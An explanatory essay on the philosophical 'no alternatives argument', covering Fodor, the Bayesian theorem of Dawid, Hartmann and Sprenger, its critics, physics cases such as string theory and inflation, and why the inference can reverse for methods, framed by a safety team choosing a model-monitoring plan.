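# Inferring that a method is probably correct because no alternative is known

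## What does it mean to argue from the lack of a known alternative?

An argument from no alternatives is the inference that something is more likely to be correct because nobody has found a rival to it. People make this argument about scientific theories, engineering methods, forecasts and plans, often by saying "it's the only game in town". The option they defend is usually a default, meaning one that a field treats as standard because nobody in it knows of a serious rival. The argument comes up often in AI safety because the field is young and has few settled methods.

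Suppose a team at an AI company must choose a safety plan before releasing a new model. Its only candidate is to have a second, weaker model read everything the new model does and pass anything suspicious to a person. When someone asks whether the plan is good enough, someone else answers that nobody has proposed anything better, and the team accepts that answer.

It isn't obvious what the meeting has just agreed to. People draw at least four conclusions from a remark like that:

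1. The plan is correct, in the sense that the picture of the danger behind it is true.
2. The plan will work.
3. The plan deserves research.
4. The team should act on the plan.

One of these conclusions can hold without the others. The team could be right that the danger lies in actions a reader could spot, and the plan could still fail because the weaker model misses half of them. A plan with one chance in five of working may be well worth a year of research, even to someone who expects it to fail. It might be sensible for the team to act on that plan if the release is going ahead anyway and the only other course is no monitoring, but to refuse if the release can wait. The premise is equally true in all these cases because it is about how the plan compares with other proposals, and the best available proposal can still be bad.

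### The only president you've got

A famous example of this argument comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor defended the view that thinking is computation carried out in an inner code, with something like words and a grammar. The first chapter opens with a line that Fodor credits to the US president Lyndon B. Johnson: "I'm the only president you've got." That is a reason to put up with a president, but weak praise for him.

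Fodor argues that the only remotely plausible psychological models of cognition treat it as computation, and that computation needs a system of representations to compute with. Since remotely plausible theories are better than no theories, he concludes that psychologists are "provisionally committed" to an inner system of representations. He considers it a reasonable research goal to find out what that system is like, and a reasonable strategy to infer its features from the psychological theories that look likely to prove true. He adds that this strategy may work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives this argument the heading "The Only Game in Town".

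The argument is more careful than the slogan. By "provisionally committed", Fodor means committed insofar as one takes the currently available theories seriously, so the belief is conditional. That commitment is supposed to follow from the earlier steps, but Fodor says that the research programme needs to be justified in practice, by showing that work along these lines is productive. The lack of a rival therefore supports a provisional belief and gives a reason to start work, but it doesn't show that the work will succeed.

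Elsewhere in the chapter, Fodor is less cautious. In concept learning, an experimental subject works out from rewards and errors that, for example, red circles and black squares go in one pile and everything else in the other. Fodor writes that only one kind of theory has ever been proposed for this, and then adds that only one kind seems conceivable. Anyone could check the first claim by reading the literature, but reading could not establish the second, because it covers every theory that anybody could ever think of. The second claim rules out unconceived alternatives, which are rival theories that fit the evidence equally well but that nobody has yet thought of.

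Fodor has a further reason for the stronger claim. What a learner comes to believe depends in a non-arbitrary way on what the learner has experienced, and it is hard to see how that could happen unless the learner forms hypotheses and the experiences confirm them. This may well be a good argument, but it would be just as good if we knew of ten rival theories, so it can't be an argument from the lack of a known alternative.

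The premise of the 1975 argument, that no alternative existed, held for about a decade. In the 1980s many researchers took up connectionist networks as an explanation of intelligent behaviour. These are webs of simple connected units that compute without any sentence-like code. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that thought has features which only a language-like system explains well. Anyone who can think that Bill is boring and Fred is funny can also think that Fred is funny and Bill is boring, and there is no upper limit on the number of new thoughts a person can put together. This reply compares two explanations on the evidence, whereas the 1975 argument relied on there being only one.

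### Known to whom, and an alternative to what?

"Nobody has proposed anything better" is a claim about what some group knows. In the team's meeting, "nobody" probably covers the people in the room and the papers they have read. An engineer at another company may have a better plan and no reason to publish it. Even when the group is an entire science, the claim only concerns what its members have found so far. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014), the philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger explicitly start from the premise that scientists have not yet found a suitable alternative, and they do not conclude that none exists.

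The strength of the argument also depends on how broadly one describes the idea that supposedly lacks rivals. Dawid and colleagues give the example of the Higgs mechanism, which physicists invoke to explain how elementary particles get their mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that no other general mechanism could account for the data, but they weren't confident in any single version of the Higgs mechanism, since it could involve one field or several, and elementary or composite particles. So they strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to find something of the general kind, without much trust in any specific model. The safety team is in a similar position. Perhaps nobody knows a rival to "have another model watch the first one", but there are dozens of ways to do that, and confidence in the general idea doesn't carry over to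 the particular version the team is considering.

We can also make rivals to the default view disappear by describing that view broadly enough to include them. Fodor comes close to doing this. Some psychologists of the time spoke of habit strength instead of hypotheses, others of attention, and others of an animal "sampling" the properties of a stimulus. Fodor argues that these are different vocabularies for the same view, and so not alternatives to it. He may be right, but as we count more theories as the same theory, the claim that there is no alternative becomes easier to make and less informative.

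Dawid and colleagues offer two rules for counting theories. Theories that make exactly the same predictions count as one, so the Copenhagen and de Broglie–Bohm versions of quantum mechanics are a single theory, even though they give very different pictures of the physical world. Theories that differ only in a detail, such as the value of one parameter, also count as one. They leave other cases to the scientists in the field, who know it best. This seems reasonable, but those scientists are usually also the people who hold the default.

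The argument also depends on the standard that a rival has to meet. For Dawid and colleagues, a genuine alternative satisfies certain theoretical constraints, fits the existing data and makes distinguishable predictions about future experiments. Fodor's standard was "remotely plausible", which let him set aside behaviourism, a known alternative in 1975 that explained actions as trained responses to the environment, with no inner representations. Fodor concedes that behaviourists reject the whole picture, gives some reasons for thinking them wrong, and calls the general question of whether their accounts are adequate "a dead issue". His premise was therefore that nobody had proposed an alternative he took seriously.

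The team's claim that it knows of no better plan also depends on an unstated standard for "better". If the release is fixed for March, a plan that needs two more years of work is not an alternative, but it becomes one if the date can move.

What a new alternative has to do also depends on whether it is a formalism, a training paradigm or a threat model. A formalism is a mathematical framework for describing something. Expected utility, for example, describes choice by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and summing the results. A new formalism competes with the old one to describe the same subject. A training paradigm is the general recipe by which companies build AI systems, at present large neural networks that learn first from text and then by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. A new paradigm has to compete on results and cost. A threat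 model is a specific account of how AI could cause serious harm. A new threat model need not replace an old one, because both can be correct, so people who say they know "no alternative" to a threat model may only mean that they have stopped adding to their list of threat models.

### When silence is evidence

"Nobody has found one, so there isn't one" is a much older form of argument, and it has a bad reputation. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Mike Oaksford and Hatice Bayindir (2005) point out that logic textbooks have listed this "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy since John Locke, while scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. Both practices seem sensible in some cases. Few people would accept that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, but few would object to calling a drug safe because thorough tests found no toxic effects.

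Hahn and Oaksford address this problem by treating the strength of an argument as a matter of probability, meaning a degree of belief from 0 ("certainly false") to 1 ("certainly true"). Bayes' rule is a formula for updating that belief when evidence comes in. One starts with a prior belief, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, and shifts towards whichever possibility makes the evidence more likely.

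Suppose there are 200 new drugs, of which 100 are toxic and 100 harmless. A test shows a toxic effect for 70 of the toxic drugs and, by mistake, for 5 of the harmless ones. A drug that shows the effect is one of 75, of which 70 are toxic, so the probability that it is toxic is about 93%. A drug that shows no effect is one of 125, of which 95 are harmless, so the probability that it is harmless is 76%, up from 50% before the test. The negative result is therefore a fair amount of evidence that the drug is harmless, though it is weaker than the evidence a positive result gives that a drug is toxic. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, report that positive results are also stronger evidence than negative ones in a wide variety of clinical and psychological tests.

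The test's sensitivity, the share of toxic drugs that it catches, matters most here. If it fell from 70% to 5%, the same as the rate of false alarms, a test that finds nothing would leave the probability at 50%, where it started. The ghost argument has the same form as the drug argument but is far weaker. Hahn and Oaksford's explanation is that nobody has much faith in our instruments for detecting ghosts, and most people thought ghosts unlikely to begin with. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) later ran experiments on whether people's judgements of such arguments respond to these factors. They took the results to support extending the Bayesian account to everyday argument.

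Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent to the extent that the search would have been expected to find it if it were there. Suppose a cat is missing, there is an even chance that it is in the spare room, and a ten-minute search would find it there 95% of the time. If the search fails, the odds become 20 to 1 that the cat is somewhere else, because a failed search is certain if the cat is elsewhere and has a 5% chance if it is in the room. A failed search is much weaker evidence if the place is a forest, where an afternoon's walk would find the cat perhaps one time in ten. The ratio is then 1 to 0.9, and the probability that the cat is not in the forest rises from 50% to about 53%.

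Statisticians call that ratio the likelihood ratio. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) also uses it to measure the strength of evidence, and he applied this sort of reasoning to missing fossils and to arguments about the origin of the universe. He also discusses selection effects, in which the method of looking determines what one can find. In the standard example, a fishing net with wide holes should catch no small fish whether or not the lake is full of them, so a hundred more casts with the same net wouldn't help one find out.

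Matthew Brewer objects to the probabilistic account in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2024), on the grounds that geologists and others who study the deep past treat missing evidence as informative even when they didn't much expect to find any. Brewer argues that they are entitled to do this because it gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. The objection is weaker than it looks, because under Bayes' rule the absence of even a slightly expected signal is slight evidence. Having a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses is a good reason to do research, but it's hard to see how it could be a reason to believe the conclusion.

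The safety team's failure to find a better proposal is evidence against the existence of good alternatives. It supports the team's own plan only indirectly, by suggesting that few alternatives could be better. Dawid and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search gives a scientific theory some support of this kind. That support may be small, though. If only the four people in the meeting looked for a better plan, and only for an afternoon, they would most likely have found nothing whether or not one exists.

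## When does a failed search for rivals support a theory?

Dawid and colleagues devised their proof partly with string theory in mind. String theory describes elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, and physicists hope it will unify gravity with the other forces. Its distinctive effects should appear only at energies far higher than any particle accelerator can reach, so nobody has tested it directly. Many physicists trust it anyway, and one reason they give is that decades of work have produced no other theory that does the same job.

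Evidence normally supports a theory because the theory predicted it, but string theory doesn't predict whether physicists will think of a rival to it. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, use a medical comparison to explain how a failed search for rivals could still be evidence. Yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease, although they don't cause it, because smoking causes both. In the argument from no alternatives, the number of rivals that exist plays the role of smoking. If there are few, scientists are less likely to find one, and the theory they already have is more likely to be right.

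### The model

Dawid and colleagues turn this idea into a model with four variables:

- **T**: the theory fits all past and future observations.
- **F**: scientists have looked for a rival and have not found one.
- **Y**: the number of rivals that exist, including those nobody has thought of. Y_k means that there are exactly k.
- **D**: how difficult the search is. This covers the hardness of the problem, the cleverness of the scientists, and the computers, experiments and mathematics available to them. D_j means difficulty level j, and a higher j means a harder search.

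T is the claim that the theory fits the observations, which is weaker than the claim that it is true. If the model were about truth, the number of rivals would always be infinite, because anyone can produce endless theories with identical predictions by adding meaningless variables to an existing one.

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many rivals exist, learning that nobody has found one tells us nothing more about the theory. In symbols, P(T|Y_k, F) = P(T|Y_k).
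2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of rivals: P(D_j|Y_k) = P(D_j).
3. More rivals never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely. So P(F|Y_k, D_j) never rises as k rises and never falls as j rises.
4. More rivals never make it more likely that the theory is right. So P(T|Y_k) never rises as k rises.
5. The number of rivals makes a real difference somewhere. There are two numbers i < k, both with some probability of being the true number, for which P(T|Y_i) > P(T|Y_k) and, at some difficulty level, P(F|Y_i, D_j) > P(F|Y_k, D_j).

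It follows that P(T|F) > P(T), so a failed search makes it more likely that the theory is right.

Philosophically, the argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Dawid and colleagues defend it by pointing out that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory when wrong ones also fit the data. Scientists often start with a theory that is fruitful but incorrect, such as Bohr's early model of the atom. The fewer wrong theories there are that fit the data, the more likely it is that scientists have found the right one.

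Dardashti and Hartmann note that this reasoning also assumes that at least one theory is right. They consider this harmless, and it is, if the requirements for counting as a theory are sound. But if physicists insist on a principle that nature doesn't obey, every theory that meets their requirements will be wrong, and a lack of rivals will be no reason to trust one.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a theory has no rivals, and otherwise it has several. The theory has a 90% chance of being right if it has no rivals, but only a 20% chance if it has several, because the right theory is then probably one of the others. Before anyone searches for rivals, the probability that the theory is right is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

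Scientists then search for rivals and find none. If there are no rivals, this result was certain. If there are several, a strong search would miss them all 20% of the time and a weak search 90% of the time. Suppose we can't tell which kind of search it was and consider the two equally likely. The chance of missing several rivals is then 55%, and the chance of finding none, whether or not they exist, is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there are no rivals rises from 0.30 to 0.3 / 0.685 = 0.44, and the probability that the theory is right rises to 0.51.

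| What we know | Probability of no rivals | Probability that the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has searched yet | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| A search of unknown strength failed | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| A strong search failed | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| A weak search failed | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The failed search is also evidence that the search was weak. Weak searches fail more often than strong ones, so the probability that this one was weak rises from 0.50 to 0.68, a larger increase than in the probability of the theory.

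Dawid and colleagues themselves warn that a failure to find rivals supports the theory but may give more support to the idea that the problem is too complicated for current science. They say the argument succeeds only if one can show that the theory gains more support than this other explanation does. They add that this is hard to prove in general, because it depends on the particular probabilities and on how one measures support.

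### Why the proof works

With only two possibilities, no rivals or several, the proof comes down to one equation:

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = P(none) × P(several) × [P(T|none) − P(T|several)] × [P(F|none) − P(F|several)]

The left side is positive if the failed search supports the theory and zero if it has no bearing on the theory. In the example, the right side is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.45, or about 0.066. Dividing this by the probability of a failed search, 0.685, gives about 0.097, which is the rise in the theory's probability from 0.41 to 0.51.

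The general proof sums terms like this over every pair of possible numbers of rivals and every difficulty level. The third and fourth assumptions ensure that neither bracket is negative, and the fifth ensures that at least one term is positive, so the total is positive.

The equation also implies that the support shrinks towards zero if we were already nearly certain how many rivals there were, if that number hardly affects whether the theory is right, or if the search would probably have failed however many rivals there were.

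Dawid and colleagues use a second theorem to answer the objection that infinitely many theories fit any set of data. The theorem treats infinity as one more possible number of rivals and assumes that the inequalities hold for it too. The result holds as long as P(Y = ∞), the probability that there are infinitely many rivals, is less than 1. A sceptic can therefore reject the argument on these grounds only if they are certain that there are infinitely many rivals.

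They also show that the average number of rivals can be misleading. Suppose we are 95% sure that a theory has at most ten rivals, and we spread the other 5% over every larger number k in proportion to 1/k². The average is then infinite, even though we are nearly sure that there are few rivals. Evidence can make an infinite average finite if its probability falls fast enough as the number of rivals grows, but it can't make a finite average infinite.

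### Adding a track record

How much a failed search supports a theory depends heavily on how likely we thought it was, before the search, that the theory had few rivals. Scientists could reasonably disagree about this. To narrow the disagreement, Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at how similar theories have done, an approach they call the meta-inductive argument.

The argument starts from the fact that correct predictions are hard to achieve. If a problem had many possible solutions, we wouldn't expect scientists to keep finding the one that later experiments confirm. So when the theories in a research programme repeatedly make correct predictions, a likely explanation is that each had few rivals. If a new theory resembles those earlier ones, we can use what we learned about how many rivals they had as our starting estimate for the new theory. Statisticians call this general approach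 empirical Bayes. The 2014 paper only sketches the argument and describes it as "at best a partial justification" for relying on failed searches.

Suppose that in the example a good track record raises the initial probability of no rivals from 0.3 to 0.6. The theory then starts with a 0.62 chance of being right, and a failed search of unknown strength raises it to 0.71. The probability that the search was weak rises only to 0.59, compared with 0.68 without the track record. Of the theory's total increase from 0.41 to 0.71, about 0.21 comes from the track record and only 0.09 from the failed search.

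Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, goes further and argues that neither the failed search nor the track record can be shown to give significant support alone. Critics can always reply that physicists found no rival because they weren't diligent or clever enough. A string of successful predictions is hard to explain that way, so the track record helps to answer this objection. But using the track record requires deciding which earlier theories are similar enough to count. The failed search helps with this, because Dawid looks at earlier theories that also seemed to have no rivals.

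Dawid adds a third argument, from unexpected explanations. Scientists sometimes develop a theory to solve one problem and later find that it solves others. He thinks this also suggests that few theories are possible. If a field has ten problems and a thousand possible theories, there is no reason to expect a theory built for one problem to solve another. If there are only two possible theories and every problem has a solution, each theory must solve five problems on average. The argument's weakness is that the problems may be connected in some deeper way, in which case many different theories would solve several at once.

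Dawid doesn't think any combination of these arguments can replace experiments. He writes that such evidence has never been conclusive in any field of science, and that it becomes significant only if experiments have confirmed other theories in the same field.

### Four responses to the theorem

In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, Tushar Menon (2018) objects that the theorem guarantees some support for a theory, but Dawid's programme needs more than negligible support, which the theorem can't guarantee. In the worked example, if the initial probability of no rivals is 1% instead of 30%, a failed search of unknown strength raises the theory's probability only from 0.207 to 0.213. Even a failed search known to be strong raises it only to 0.234.

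Menon argues that the argument is significant only if one adjusts the starting probabilities in an implausible way. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field. This may well be true of particle physics, but Menon's objection still applies to fields without successes. The 2014 paper acknowledges a similar limit for philosophy. Philosophers often favour a theory because nobody has found another consistent answer, but their theories have no record of empirical tests from which to estimate the argument's strength.

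Dardashti and Hartmann answer the same worry differently. They agree that direct evidence is typically better, but say that even a little indirect evidence for string theory may be a reason to keep developing it. That supports pursuit, the decision that an idea deserves work, but it doesn't answer Menon's objection.

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* objects to the fourth assumption and says that the proof begs the question against an empiricist, meaning here someone who thinks that only observations of a theory's own subject matter can support it. An empiricist sees no reason why a theory's probability should depend on how many rivals it has. Scientists don't pick theories at random, so we can't divide the probability equally among all the theories that might exist. And if we argue that scientists are more likely to choose correctly when there are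 fewer options, we are using facts about scientists as evidence for their theory, which the empiricist rejects.

Dawid's 2017 paper contains what amounts to a reply. Anyone who trusts an experimentally confirmed theory to get its next prediction right is assuming that few other theories fit the same data but predict something else. Without that assumption, they would have no reason to trust this theory over the others. So the empiricist already believes that the number of rivals matters. This seems right for most empiricists, though not for a strict follower of Karl Popper, who held that past success gives us no grounds to expect future success.

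Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample, in which a theory becomes less likely after it loses a rival. There are ten hypotheses, each with a probability of 10%, and a background claim that is true if one of the first five is right and false otherwise. We learn that the first hypothesis is impossible, which lowers the probability of the background claim from 50% to 44%. Van Basshuysen argues that we should therefore lower our confidence in the four remaining hypotheses that imply the claim, and by his calculation they end up at 9.9% each.

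This counts the same information twice. If we remove the first hypothesis, the other nine rise to 11% each. The four that imply the background claim then add up to 44%, which already includes the drop in that claim's probability. But van Basshuysen is right that, in general, it matters why a rival drops out. If an experiment refutes one hypothesis and also counts against another, the second can lose probability even though it has one fewer rival. The fourth assumption is therefore only plausible as a claim about what usually happens, when we don't know the details.

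The second assumption, that difficulty is independent of the number of rivals, also looks doubtful. For example, a crossword with very strict rules is both hard to solve and unlikely to have many solutions. In *A note on “The no alternatives argument”*, Herzberg (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need this assumption. He also discusses some of the other assumptions and the limits of the argument.

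Daniele Oriti, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, mainly questions the proof's premise. In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti (2017) argues that a whole scientific community never literally comes up with only one idea. When scientists say there is no alternative, they have usually either set requirements that only one theory meets, such as that a theory of quantum gravity must also unify all the forces, or compared several theories and dismissed some as too undeveloped to count, even though those theories may have had far fewer people and much less money behind them. In both cases, the scientists have already assessed the theories by some other standard. Their claim that there is no alternative is the outcome of that assessment, and Oriti thinks we should examine the standard itself. He worries that treating the outcome as new evidence strengthens the consensus without testing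 it.

This is the most damaging of the four responses, because it applies no matter how good the mathematics is. In the model, F is the plain fact that scientists looked for a rival and found none. If they found three and rejected them for reasons that favour the default, F is false, or true only because of how they defined "rival". Dismissing a theory as undeveloped also gives no reason to think it doesn't fit the data, so the dismissal can't be evidence that few rivals exist.

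Oriti's example of the first explanation of a newly discovered phenomenon is less convincing. He thinks the argument would raise confidence in that explanation merely because it came first and no alternative exists yet, then lower it as soon as somebody proposed another. But a search that has barely begun is a weak one, and in the worked example a weak search raises confidence in the theory only from 0.41 to 0.43. It is also not strange to lose some confidence in a theory after learning that a different one fits the same data.

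Oriti recommends that scientists develop as many alternatives as possible, especially when experiments are scarce. Supporters of the argument largely accept this. Dardashti and Hartmann say that a failed search is informative only if the community has tried to explore the space of possible theories, and that physicists may have to change how they work to meet this condition. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, says that taking such evidence seriously is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes, not to suppress them. Oriti still doubts, however, that the searches so far have been very informative.

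### String theory, cosmic inflation and other test cases

*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (Wolf, 2023) describes how supporters of string theory use all three of Dawid's arguments. To argue that alternatives are lacking, they say that replacing point particles with strings is the only known way to extend the methods of particle physics to gravity. For unexpected explanations, they point out that string theory produces the particle thought to carry gravity and accounts for the entropy of certain black holes by counting their microscopic states. For the track record, they cite the standard model, the experimentally confirmed theory of the known particles, which uses many of the same principles.

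The first of these claims depends on which principles one refuses to give up. Wolf quotes the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who says that researchers in loop quantum gravity, a competing approach, also call their theory the "only game in town". Each group is right by its own assumptions. If the principles behind the standard model hold at the smallest scales, there is a good case that string theory is the only option, but physicists don't know whether they do. Wolf also mentions two setbacks for string theory. Experiments haven't found the supersymmetric particles that many string theorists expected, and the theory seems to favour a negative value for the cosmological constant, which is connected with the expansion of the universe, although string theorists still dispute this.

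There is also disagreement about the track record. Any successor to the standard model has to reproduce its predictions, so treating those successes as extra support for string theory may seem like double counting. Wolf reports Dawid's reply that the evidence is instead how often this way of doing physics has worked, which neither theory predicts.

Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, argues that relying too much on evidence of this kind makes science less reliable, and that string theory illustrates this well. Part of the dispute is about the word "confirmation", which Rovelli takes to mean evidence strong enough to accept a belief. Dardashti and Hartmann reply that for a Bayesian, a theory whose probability rises from 1% to 5% has gained confirmation, although nobody should accept it. They thereby resolve the verbal disagreement but concede Rovelli's main point,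 since someone can agree that string theory has gained confirmation in this sense and still think it is probably wrong.

Cosmic inflation is a useful second case because it has some experimental support, though not enough to settle the matter. The theory holds that the universe expanded enormously for a brief period very early in its history. Wolf went through Dawid's three arguments and concluded that there isn't yet a compelling case for inflation without further observations:

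- **Unexpected explanations:** strong. Inflation accounts neatly for several long-standing puzzles in cosmology.
- **No alternatives:** premature. Other viable theories exist, and cosmologists haven't finished assessing them.
- **Track record:** weak. Inflation extends successful theories, but those theories don't require it.

Wolf considers the last verdict the most important. He compares inflation with the Higgs mechanism and with the use of general relativity to predict gravitational waves. In those cases, experiments had already confirmed the underlying theories, and consistency with them gave physicists strong reason to expect the new prediction to hold. Inflation is attractive mainly because it explains things well. Wolf thinks the earlier successes don't carry over to a theory connected more loosely to confirmed ones. Dawid and the philosopher Casey McCoy had also assessed inflation,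 and Wolf largely agrees with them about the first two arguments but disagrees about the track record.

Dawid has also used his criteria against a theory. MOND (modified Newtonian dynamics) explains the motion of galaxies by changing the laws of motion or gravity, whereas most physicists suppose that there is unseen dark matter. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) argue that the defence MOND's supporters give is most plausibly understood as an appeal to the lack of alternatives and to unexpected explanations, and that this defence fails. This is some reassurance that a theory doesn't meet the criteria just because it has loyal supporters.

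Physicists and philosophers continue to apply these arguments to new cases. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (2025) uses Dawid's approach to assess equivalent theories of gravity, and warns against mistaking this kind of confirmation for the traditional kind. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) considers superdeterminism, which explains the strange correlations of quantum mechanics by denying that experimenters' choices of measurement are independent of the particles they measure. The paper says that supporters of superdeterminism could in principle argue from a lack of alternatives, as string theorists do. But it finds superdeterminism far from the only viable route to a fundamental theory, partly because its supporters haven't made clear what it would achieve.

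*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) examines a principle rather than a theory. Naturalness is roughly the idea that a good theory shouldn't need very finely adjusted numbers to match what we observe. Its defenders could say that physicists should keep trusting it because it has worked before. The paper accepts that the track record is real, but argues that it supports only the part of the idea that already had a solid basis, not the part that physicists dispute. Like Wolf's objection to inflation, this is a disagreement about what the past successes support, and more successes of the same kind wouldn't resolve it.

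## Does the same reasoning hold for methods?

The proof that a failed search for alternatives supports a theory is about whether the theory fits the observations. People also argue that a method, such as a medical treatment, an engineering design or the safety team's monitoring plan, probably works because no alternative is known. The proof doesn't carry over to methods, because it relies on features that theories have and methods often lack. Sometimes, learning that nobody knows of another method should even make us less confident in the one we have.

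### How methods differ from theories

Several methods can work at once. Aspirin and ibuprofen both relieve headaches, and the arrival of ibuprofen gave no reason to doubt aspirin. By contrast, if two theories predict different results for the same experiment, at least one of them is wrong, so every rival that fits the data is another way for our own theory to be wrong. *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future* (Virmajoki, 2022) makes a similar point about applying arguments about rival theories to other fields. The Beatles could have performed "Yesterday" differently, but it would be nonsense to conclude that the version we have might be wrong.

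Rivals do count against the claim that a method is the best, since only one method can be better than all the others. A long search that finds nothing better is evidence for that claim, much as it is for a theory, though even the best method may not work.

It is usually fair to assume that at least one theory is right, because some description must fit how nature behaves, but a problem may have no working method at all. Geometers spent about two thousand years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one. Ruling out a theory's rivals normally shifts some of their probability to the theory that is left, but ruling out a method's rivals may only make it more probable that nothing works.

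Finally, the number of working methods depends on how hard the problem is, because a hard problem is partly one that few methods solve. For theories, by contrast, Dawid and colleagues assume that difficulty is independent of the number of rivals. If a physicist decides that quantum gravity is a very hard subject, that affects how likely physicists are to find a rival to string theory, but it isn't direct evidence about string theory itself. An engineer who decides that a problem is very hard has a reason to doubt every proposed solution, including their own.

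One could try to save the model by redefining difficulty to cover only the searchers' skill, time and equipment. Dawid and colleagues similarly limit their difficulty variable to factors unrelated to the number of rivals, and say that the two are therefore independent "by construction". Redefining difficulty this way restores independence for methods, but it violates another assumption, that having more rivals never makes the option we have more likely to be right. If a problem has many working solutions, it is probably easy, so the known method is more likely to work too.

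Losing the independence assumption isn't enough to reverse the argument, since Herzberg showed that the theorem can survive without it. The argument reverses because of the second failure, when a larger number of rivals makes the option we already have more likely to be correct.

### A case where the inference reverses

In an invented example, a problem is equally likely to be tractable, meaning that at least one method within our reach solves it and probably several do, or intractable, meaning that hardly any method does. We know one method, which has a 60% chance of working if the problem is tractable and a 10% chance if it isn't. Before anyone looks for other methods, the probability that ours works is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

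People then look for another method and find none. The chance of this was 30% if the problem is tractable and 90% if it is intractable, so the overall chance was 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem is tractable falls from 0.5 to 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25. The probability that our method works is now 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225, so learning that it has no known rival lowers that probability by about a third.

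| What we learn | Probability that the problem is tractable | Probability that the known method works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| The search found no other method | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| A much weaker search found no other method | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| The search found another method | 0.88 | 0.54 |

The weaker search in the table finds nothing 90% of the time if the problem is tractable and 95% of the time if it isn't, so its failure barely changes how likely the problem is to be tractable. With theories, a failed strong search supports the default more than a failed weak one does, but here it leaves the default less likely to be correct than a failed weak search would.

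The equation behind the theorem gives the same result. With "tractable" and "intractable" in place of "no rivals" and "several", its right side is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) × (0.3 − 0.9), or −0.075. Both brackets were positive in the theory example, but the second is negative here because a failed search is now less likely in the situation that favours our method. Dividing by the probability of a failed search, 0.6, gives −0.125, which is the fall from 0.35 to 0.225.

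Having even one plausible candidate is a sign that the problem can be solved, but the 0.35 already includes that evidence.

A better reply is that a long list of proposals doesn't always mean that a problem is easy. A character in Chekhov's *The Cherry Orchard* says that when people suggest many remedies for a disease, it can't be cured. Doctors who have a good treatment tend to stop proposing new ones, so a large number of untested proposals can be a sign that a problem is hard. The example therefore works best if "another method" means one that has at least passed a serious test. A second proposal that nobody has tried is much weaker evidence about whether the problem is tractable.

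The lack of known alternatives matters most as evidence when we can't simply try a method out, either because it must work the first time or because its failure would be hard to notice. Engineers, unlike string theorists, can often test their ideas directly. If a bridge has carried traffic for fifty years, we don't need to consider alternative designs to conclude that its design works.

### When some method must work

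The lack of a known alternative can still be evidence that a method is correct if we know that the problem has a solution. We might know this from an existence proof, which shows that a solution exists but doesn't necessarily provide one, or from a natural system that already solves the problem.

Suppose that traders arrive in a valley every spring from the far side of a mountain range. There must be a way through, but the traders won't say where it is. Surveyors have mapped the range carefully and found only one gap that might be passable. If that gap is a dead end, they missed another route, which careful surveyors probably wouldn't do. Their failure to find another route is therefore a good reason to trust the gap. If nobody had ever come over the mountains, the same survey would suggest that the range has no way through, and the gap would look less promising than it did before the survey.

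In the numerical example, learning that the problem is tractable raises the probability that our method works from 0.35 to 0.6 before we consider the search. If our method fails, some other method must work, and a strong search would probably find it. Suppose the search finds nothing 15% of the time if our method fails and 40% of the time if it works, since there may then be nothing else to find. The overall chance of finding nothing is still 30%, as before. A failed search then raises the probability that our method works from 0.6 to 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8.

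The search has to be strong for this to happen. If it would come up empty 95% of the time when our method fails and 97% of the time when it works, finding nothing raises the probability that the method works only from 0.6 to about 0.605. Communications engineering got an existence proof of this kind in 1948, when Claude Shannon proved that, for any speed up to a fixed limit, there are codes that carry messages over a noisy line almost without error. Practical codes close to that limit did not come into use until the 1990s. An engineer in 1960 could be sure that good codes existed, but that was little reason to think that the best code then in use was one of them.

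A failed search for alternatives can support our method even if we aren't certain that a solution exists, but we do need to be fairly confident that one does. The first example assumed that once we know whether the problem is tractable, the success of our method has no bearing on whether people find another. If we use the new figures for the tractable case and return to an even chance that the problem is tractable, a failed search still lowers the probability that our method works, from 0.35 to 0.275. It raises that probability only if we initially thought the problem was more than 80% likely to be tractable. At exactly 80%, the two effects cancel and the probability stays the same. The threshold would be different with other figures.

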